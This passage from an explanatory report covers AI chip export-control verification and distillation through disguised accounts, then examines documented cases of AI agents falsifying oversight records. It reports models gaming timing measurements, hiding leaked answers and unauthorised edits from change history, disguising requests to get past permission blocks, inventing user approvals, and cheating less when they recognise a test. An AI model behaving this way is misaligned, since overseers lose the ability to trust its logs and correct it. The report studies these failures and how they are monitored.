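A chip can respond only when it is switched on and connected, so the regulator learns nothing from a chip on a ship or in a warehouse. This gap is serious because the buyer in the dummy-server case claimed to be storing its servers, and could have explained a lack of responses by saying that the servers were still in their boxes.

The regulator could set a deadline for every chip to respond, and it could also ask owners to send in a few chips. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. If a fifth of a company's chips have gone to China, the chance that a random sample of 20 includes none of them is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 percent. Staff at the embassy or consulate would have to switch the chips on, since the owner might send replicas with the right serial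 numbers.

The burden on owners would be small. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 chips at an American computing centre that had to replace about 0.45 percent of them a year anyway. But BIS would need a central register of who owns which chip, and diplomatic posts would need storage space and trained staff.

Video is cheaper than visits or returns but easier to fake. An owner could replace a live feed with one generated by AI, as fraudsters do in identity checks. Avellar and Grunewald propose remedies similar to those used against such fraud. The auditor would give staff unpredictable instructions, such as to open a particular rack or hold up a code.

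Location is also only part of what the controls are about. A chip can be where its owner says it is and still do work for a customer in China over the internet. The regulator can't detect this from response times, so it would have to examine who rents the chips and what they use them for.

### What CSET concluded

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares these options by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they are. It finds response-time checks and physical inspections the most feasible, and favours a central response-time system with inspectors following up the leads. CSET's companion cost-benefit analysis finds response-time checks more cost-effective than inspections.

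CSET expects such a system to help enforcement by generating leads and raising smugglers' costs, at a price it calls "feasible but non-trivial". It also warns that significant shortcomings, which it believes have received too little attention, limit the system's effectiveness and net value. A smuggler who has to extract keys from thousands of chips, or keep them permanently disconnected from the regulator's servers, has more work to do than one who buys stickers. But a chip's failure to respond is only a reason to send an inspector and doesn't prove that the chip is in China.

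Avellar and Grunewald would have chip manufacturers such as Nvidia run the servers. CSET would give the job to an outside body certified by BIS, to avoid conflicts of interest. That concern seems reasonable, because a chip company that reports a diversion may lose a customer, and the contractor paid by the steel mill in Tangshan helped the mill hide its emissions. CSET would also make a single organization responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales.

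### The argument over a legal requirement

The Chip Security Act would require some kind of check. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a version in March 2026. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed its tracking requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Trade associations have also asked for years of further review, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the checks.

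Nvidia seems to have been less doubtful in private. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes an MIT Technology Review interview in which Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, said that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the idea in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster is a cosponsor of the bill, the representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. But his account fits other evidence. The campaign group quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop", and independent experts told Reuters that Nvidia's chips already contained much of the necessary technology.

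In the summer of 2025, Beijing summoned Nvidia's representatives over American plans for location tracking and alleged security risks in the company's H20 chip, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). Besides feasibility, a chip company that sells in both countries could reasonably worry that Chinese buyers would avoid chips that report to a server the United States trusts.

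The bill leaves a lot of room for weak checks. The committee's version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that periodic visits need not be random or unannounced, so an owner could prepare. The objection is sound, since Sun and his partner prepared their replicas before an inspection they knew was coming. The department would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement.

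Congress is close to a decision on new chip export controls. In July 2026, lawmakers moved to put the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills into the annual defence bill, which Beijing denounced as a threat to global supply chains (Chow (2026), *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip measures (Political Wire (2026), *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that his was the last approval needed and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed. The text of the defence bill followed on 8 December. RIA Novosti reported the next day that the bill, which Congress had not yet passed, tightens the limits on chip exports to China.

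### Disguised customers of AI services

A company in China can also benefit from American AI without the chips, by sending questions to an American model and training its own model on the answers. Developers call this distillation, and companies often use it to make smaller versions of their own models. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing products, and Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China. A Chinese developer who wants Claude's answers in bulk therefore has to disguise its identity.

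In February 2026 Anthropic published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, in which it accused three Chinese AI companies of doing this. It counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 |

That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Spreading the questions across many accounts made each one look ordinary. Some of the accounts came through resellers, and one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers.

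When the copiers identified themselves, they controlled what they entered and gave false information. But Anthropic's own servers recorded their requests, which had to contain the questions they wanted answered.

Anthropic exposed the accounts by comparing them with each other, and describes groups with identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It linked the groups to particular companies through network addresses and other request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

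Such details make the accusation more credible than a count alone, but Anthropic published its conclusions without the underlying records. It competes with the companies it accused and supports tighter chip controls, so it has an interest in the result. Shared payments and timing are good evidence that one operator ran many accounts, but it is harder to link that operator to a particular company, especially when a reseller stands between them. Outsiders cannot check how Anthropic made that link.

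The US government made a broader accusation on 8 September 2026, when three security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique when the two governments discussed it in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Distillation is a standard technique, but that defence does not address the charge that customers disguised who they were.

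It is also unclear how much the copying helped. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up as much as they have. Two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several. Counting exchanges cannot resolve this, because training on a few thousand well-chosen answers may improve a model more than training on millions of routine ones.

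## Have AI systems falsified the records used to oversee them?

In the cases described so far, people falsified the data. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by running commands and editing files. It writes much of its own record as it works, so it may falsify that record without anyone telling it to. A few models have done this, though the documented cases are rare and mostly minor. The most detailed accounts come from Anthropic's disclosures about its own models.

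### Who writes the record

Someone checking an agent's work can consult several records, some of which the model writes itself:

| Record | Does the model write it? |
|---|---|
| Written reasoning before each step | Yes |
| Log of actions and tool calls | The model writes the commands, and other software records them |
| Files and their change history | Mostly, since the model edits the files and can often run the program that keeps the history |
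| Test results | A test program does, but the model may have written or changed the tests |
| Final report to the user | Yes |
| Readings of internal activity | No, separate software computes them |

A separate log store can protect the record of a model's actions, but it preserves any false labels the model attached to its commands. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report on a model released only to selected partners, describes an agent whose instructions allowed only read-only actions. It issued a command that would have posted a comment online, and labelled it as a trial run that would post nothing. When the system denied the command, the model claimed to have issued it by accident. Anyone who relied on the label would have misunderstood the command, even though the rest of the log was accurate.

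An agent's written reasoning is especially useful because the agent often states its plan there before carrying it out. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI compared two automatic monitors on a model that cheated at programming tasks. The monitor that could read the model's reasoning caught 95 percent of the cheating, while the one that saw only the model's actions caught 60 percent. The team then trained the model with a penalty for reasoning that the monitor flagged. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer mentioned it in its reasoning.

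A developer can therefore damage this record, even by accident, by trying to clean it up. Anthropic says Mythos Preview's reasoning is generally readable and a good guide to its actions, but adds that a training incident may have changed how this and other recent models use it.

The reasoning is also becoming harder to read. In June 2026 Anthropic released a new model as Claude Fable 5, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions and is for vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for both reports that Mythos 5 writes denser reasoning than earlier models, with more jargon and, on rare occasions, almost completely illegible passages. The worst passages came from a card puzzle used in training, where the model used invented jargon, odd punctuation and emojis. It typically returned to ordinary language shortly before using a tool or answering a person, so the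 final answer would have given little sign of how unreadable the reasoning was.

### Measurement tampering

Developers train a model by rewarding it for good scores, which they calculate from measurements such as how many tests a program passes. A model can raise its score by doing better work or by measurement tampering, which means interfering with the measurements so that they look good even though the work isn't.

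Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues described the problem early on in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). They built four text datasets in which several measurements are meant to show whether something happened, such as whether a program works correctly. The task is to find examples where every measurement is positive but the good outcome did not occur. The detector gets trustworthy answers for only a small set of easier examples, because in practice people can check simple work but not always the hardest. The team's methods beat simple ones on most of the datasets, but were far from perfect.

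As with sensors, agreement between several measurements proves little if one agent can reach them all.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported a case in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). When METR asked OpenAI's o3 model to make a program run faster, the model altered the timing used to score the program, so it looked fast whatever its real speed. METR found various kinds of cheating in about 30 percent of o3's attempts at one set of research tasks, where the model could see exactly how the scoring worked, but in under 1 percent of attempts at a broader set.

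METR asked o3 ten times whether such behaviour fitted the user's intentions, and it answered no every time. o3 therefore probably did not simply misunderstand the task, although a model's later answers about its own conduct could also be false.

### What Claude Mythos Preview concealed

In METR's case, the altered timing was visible in the code, but early versions of Claude Mythos Preview sometimes hid what they had done. Anthropic made the first of these versions available to its staff on 24 February 2026. It found that in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions during internal testing, the model did something it appeared to recognize as forbidden and then tried to conceal it.

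In one case, the model had instructions not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. While fixing another problem, it searched too broadly and saw the answer, apparently by accident. It submitted the leaked figure without disclosing where it came from, and chose a margin of error that would not look suspicious. (A summary elsewhere in the system card has the model trying to solve the question independently, which does not quite match.)

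In another case, the model edited files it had no permission to edit and made sure the changes would not appear in the change history. It added a comment with an innocent explanation for part of this, and Anthropic considers that explanation technically plausible. In a third case, the model acknowledged that a block on its permissions was appropriate but tried to get past it by disguising its request. A second automatic check stopped the attempt.

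Anthropic also found that early versions, when asked to look for security flaws in software, occasionally inserted flaws and reported them as discoveries. This happened only in an isolated test environment. Inserting flaws falsified the evidence more thoroughly than a false report alone would have, because anyone who checked the software would have found the flaws.

An automatic monitor that reads transcripts afterwards found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. This is lower than the one in 100,000 above, but it counts only clear cases in programming sessions, while the earlier figure covers interactions of any kind. Anthropic adds that the rate may be higher where there is more occasion to cover something up. Even at one in 100,000, a service with ten million interactions a day would have a hundred cover-ups a day.

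Anthropic had looked for such behaviour before it released the model to staff in February. A team from several departments spent 24 hours running about a dozen kinds of test, found no sign of a consistent hidden goal, and recommended going ahead. The worst behaviour appeared only later, in monitored use. Anthropic says the tests missed it because it was rare, because its automatic testers struggle to imitate very long working sessions, and because the small group with access could not reproduce the variety of real work.

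The two cover-ups that Anthropic examined most closely came from internal programming sessions, so they must have happened in the six weeks between 24 February and 7 April, when Anthropic published the system card. Anthropic does not say how long each went unnoticed.

It changed the training several times in response and found no clear cover-up by the final version. That is encouraging, but how encouraging depends on the number of sessions checked, as with factory inspections that find nothing. If cover-ups still occurred in one session in a million, a check of a million sessions would have about a 37 percent chance of finding none, and it would take three million sessions to bring that chance down to 5 percent. The final version still took reckless shortcuts in many lower-stakes settings.

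Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day, acknowledges "active obfuscation in rare cases" by earlier versions of the model. It rates the overall risk of serious harm from the model's own misconduct as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic also admits errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It does not think these errors made this model dangerous, but it considers that the same standard of care would not be good enough for more capable models.

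### The models that followed

While monitoring Mythos 5, Anthropic again found workarounds that erased their own traces, in fewer than one in 100,000 of the model's outputs. It found none that the model had hidden from its user. In the example Anthropic describes, the model lacked permission to edit the files it needed, so it set up a workaround that would delete itself after use. The model described the workaround in its final message and left a note about it in a memory file.

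The same monitoring found another kind of false record. Mythos 5 invented the result of a security check on a software package in one case, and in another it invented a message from the user approving a change to an experiment, then made the change. Inventions that could affect security occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 completions. A false approval is particularly serious because overseers rely on approvals to show that a person made the decision. The system card also describes one case in which Claude tried to pass its code off as a human's to avoid a second review, and another in which it falsely reported testing its work end to end.

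Anthropic also ran a direct test on its internal systems. All the Claude models it tested sometimes concealed having seen data they had been told not to use, and they admitted it less often when the instructions described using the data as "cheating". Mythos 5 was dishonest about as often as the others, but much more likely to mention without being asked that it had seen the data.

In another test, models had to summarize programming work that contained clear failures, such as failing tests. Earlier Claude models left out the failures more than half the time. Mythos 5 did much better than most of them, though slightly worse than Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic chose sessions in which a model had already misled its user, so these rates do not apply to ordinary work.

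It is hard to tell from these figures whether concealment became more or less common between April and June, because Anthropic sorted the incidents into different categories each time. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5 got around restrictions about as often as Mythos Preview.

Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" with the next version, Claude Fable 5.1, and kept it there for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November 2026. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with the "low" rating in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The rating covers every way a model might cause serious harm against its developer's wishes, so the increase does not show that models falsified records more often.

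An outside test gives more direct evidence about Fable 5.2, though its author calls it very tentative. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes running the model on tasks that tempt it to cheat. It cheated in about 10 percent of attempts, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. The model's innocent-sounding account of its solutions nearly persuaded a person that even these cases were grading errors. Closer inspection showed that the account was false. The model had claimed to use slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the difference changed what the solution did.

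### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind have disclosed

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported finding deception in 2.1 percent of the model's reasoning responses on conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, down from 4.8 percent for o3. GPT-5's rate is thousands of times higher than Anthropic's rates for cover-ups, but OpenAI counted a much wider range of behaviour, including overstated confidence and false claims to have completed a task. The difference therefore doesn't show which company's models are more honest. OpenAI's count also depended on a monitor reading the model's reasoning, so it would miss deception that wasn't evident there.

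In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether the company's models could act without an overseer noticing and how well the models understood their own circumstances. None showed a worrying level of either ability. The result is more than a year old, and because the tests measured ability in set tasks, they don't show how often models falsify records in ordinary use.

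Anthropic has disclosed more incidents than the other two, but this is weak evidence that its models have caused more. A company that monitors most of its internal traffic and publishes what it finds will report more than one that looks less closely or publishes less.

### Shortcuts or warning signs

Anthropic is "fairly confident" that Mythos Preview was trying to finish users' tasks, though by unwanted means, and had no separate hidden goal. During training, for instance, the model sometimes got around restrictions to reach the internet, but in every case Anthropic observed, it used the access only for its task. The most serious incidents were discovered, and changes in training seem to have made them rarer.

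The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, has drawn up a list of warning signs that people may be losing control of AI systems. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* matches the same incidents to that list. It also notes Anthropic's admission that reckless and deceptive behaviour does "not appear to be completely absent" from the final version.

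The disagreement is largely about what the undetected cases are like. A monitor finds clumsy cover-ups but misses successful ones, because their records look normal. Anthropic argues that a model with a lasting hidden goal would have to conceal it in an enormous number of sessions, and that a model that was not very good at concealment would slip up in some of them. Anthropic has seen no such slips from earlier models. But it gives this argument less weight for Mythos Preview, because that model was a larger improvement in abilities over its predecessor than previous releases were. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists among its limitations the possibility that models have stronger covert abilities than the company believes.

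The argument gives good reason to doubt that the model has a lasting hidden plan, but much weaker reason to doubt that it occasionally covers up a shortcut, which doesn't require consistent deception and may leave only one false record among thousands of true ones. Anthropic may well be right about the motive, but missing changes will mislead anyone who relies on a change history, whether the model hid them to serve a secret plan or to finish a programming task.

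### When the model recognizes a test

Like Volkswagen's cars, an AI model may behave better when it recognizes a test, which makes the results a poor guide to ordinary use.

Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity during its main set of behavioural tests. In about 29 percent of the transcripts, it found signs that the model had considered whether it was being tested, usually without writing this down. In 465 transcripts of real programming work, it found such signs in only seven of about 2,700 turns. The cover-up rates come from internal use, so recognition of tests probably affects them less than it affects the results of staged tests.

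Anthropic then weakened the internal patterns associated with tests while an early version of the model was running. The model became somewhat more willing to help with misuse, but hardly more deceptive. No transcript scored above 4 for deception on a scale of 1 to 10. A similar experiment on Mythos 5 produced no dramatic changes. This is fairly good evidence that the models were not hiding extreme misconduct in these tests. But Anthropic's different ways of measuring test recognition gave inconsistent results, so it may not have weakened all the relevant patterns.

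Mythos 5.2, the newest model, recognizes tests more often than Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes figures from its system card. In 43 percent of test transcripts, an automatic judge connected internal signs of test recognition to a specific choice the model made, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. The figure for Mythos Preview was 29 percent, but it came from a different measure. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much this recognition changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better than usual, or it might take a risk because it assumes nothing is real.

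peralice measured the effect in one environment designed to tempt models to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of attempts. When the instructions began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in only 7 percent. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent.

Suppose a model cheats 34 percent of the time when it does not recognize a test and 7 percent when it does, and it recognizes 40 percent of tests. The tests would then show

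0.6 × 34% + 0.4 × 7% = about 23%

although the model would cheat 34 percent of the time in ordinary work. The real correction could be larger or smaller, since peralice's figures come from a single environment and the added line may have acted partly as a warning against cheating.

### Readings of internal activity

Monitors that read a model's internal activity do not depend on what it writes. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. To find the pattern for a concept, such as being in a test, researchers run the model on many pairs of prompts that are alike except that one of each pair contains the concept. They then calculate

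direction = average activations with the concept − average activations without it

A simple detector called a probe scores new activations by how closely they match this direction. Anthropic also uses a tool that translates activations into short phrases in ordinary language.

These readings supported the case that early versions of Mythos Preview knowingly hid things. When the model chose the margin of error for its leaked answer, patterns related to avoiding suspicion were active. In a training exercise, the model deleted a test file despite instructions not to modify such files, and reported success without mentioning the deletion. It never wrote about how its work would be graded, but the translation tool produced phrases about grading for roughly a tenth of the text. A second tool found signs of rule-breaking but no signs of thoughts about a grader. Anthropic trusts the translation tool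 here and suspects the second was too limited, but nobody can check either against a known true answer.

For Mythos 5, Anthropic ran probes on every transcript during most of the later stages of training. But it warns that the translation tool can make things up, and that a phrase about deception shows only that the model associates the situation with deception, not that it plans to deceive. A model asked to investigate a fraud would presumably produce such phrases too.

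Training can also make probe readings unreliable, much as OpenAI's model learned to stop writing about its cheating when it was penalized for bad reasoning. Anthropic says it never used probe scores directly as a training signal, but it did sometimes fix training problems that the probes revealed, which is a weaker form of the same pressure.

In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, would concentrate on safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. Lindsey reports that translating internal activity into text is proving workable, and that such tools are becoming the basis of monitors Anthropic already runs on deployed models. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

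### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic runs the monitors, chooses which incidents to publish and has a commercial interest in how its models look. As an extra check for the June system card, it gave one of its models, Mythos Preview, access to many internal discussions and asked whether the draft assessment of Mythos 5 was fair. Mythos Preview judged that it was, but mistakenly wrote as if it were the model being assessed. Anthropic thought the review was slightly too positive. It had also found that the model tended to produce something very similar to its own earlier reviews unless instructed to avoid them. A reviewer from the same developer, with similar training, may also share the blind spots of the model under review.

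Outside evaluators are a stronger check. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had received access similar to that of its employees. It compared them to bank examiners working inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

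OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Evaluators with this kind of access could compare a company's published rates with its raw transcripts and look for cover-ups that its monitors missed. But they rely on the company's own records, so they cannot recover an action that nobody logged. The agreed scope of their review may also exclude the most important transcripts. Unlike bank examiners, who have a legal right of access, these evaluators need the company's consent.

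Outsiders have begun to publish findings about what happens inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports that in November METR estimated that AI was speeding up the company's AI research by a factor of about 1.9. That estimate does not show whether the models' records are true.
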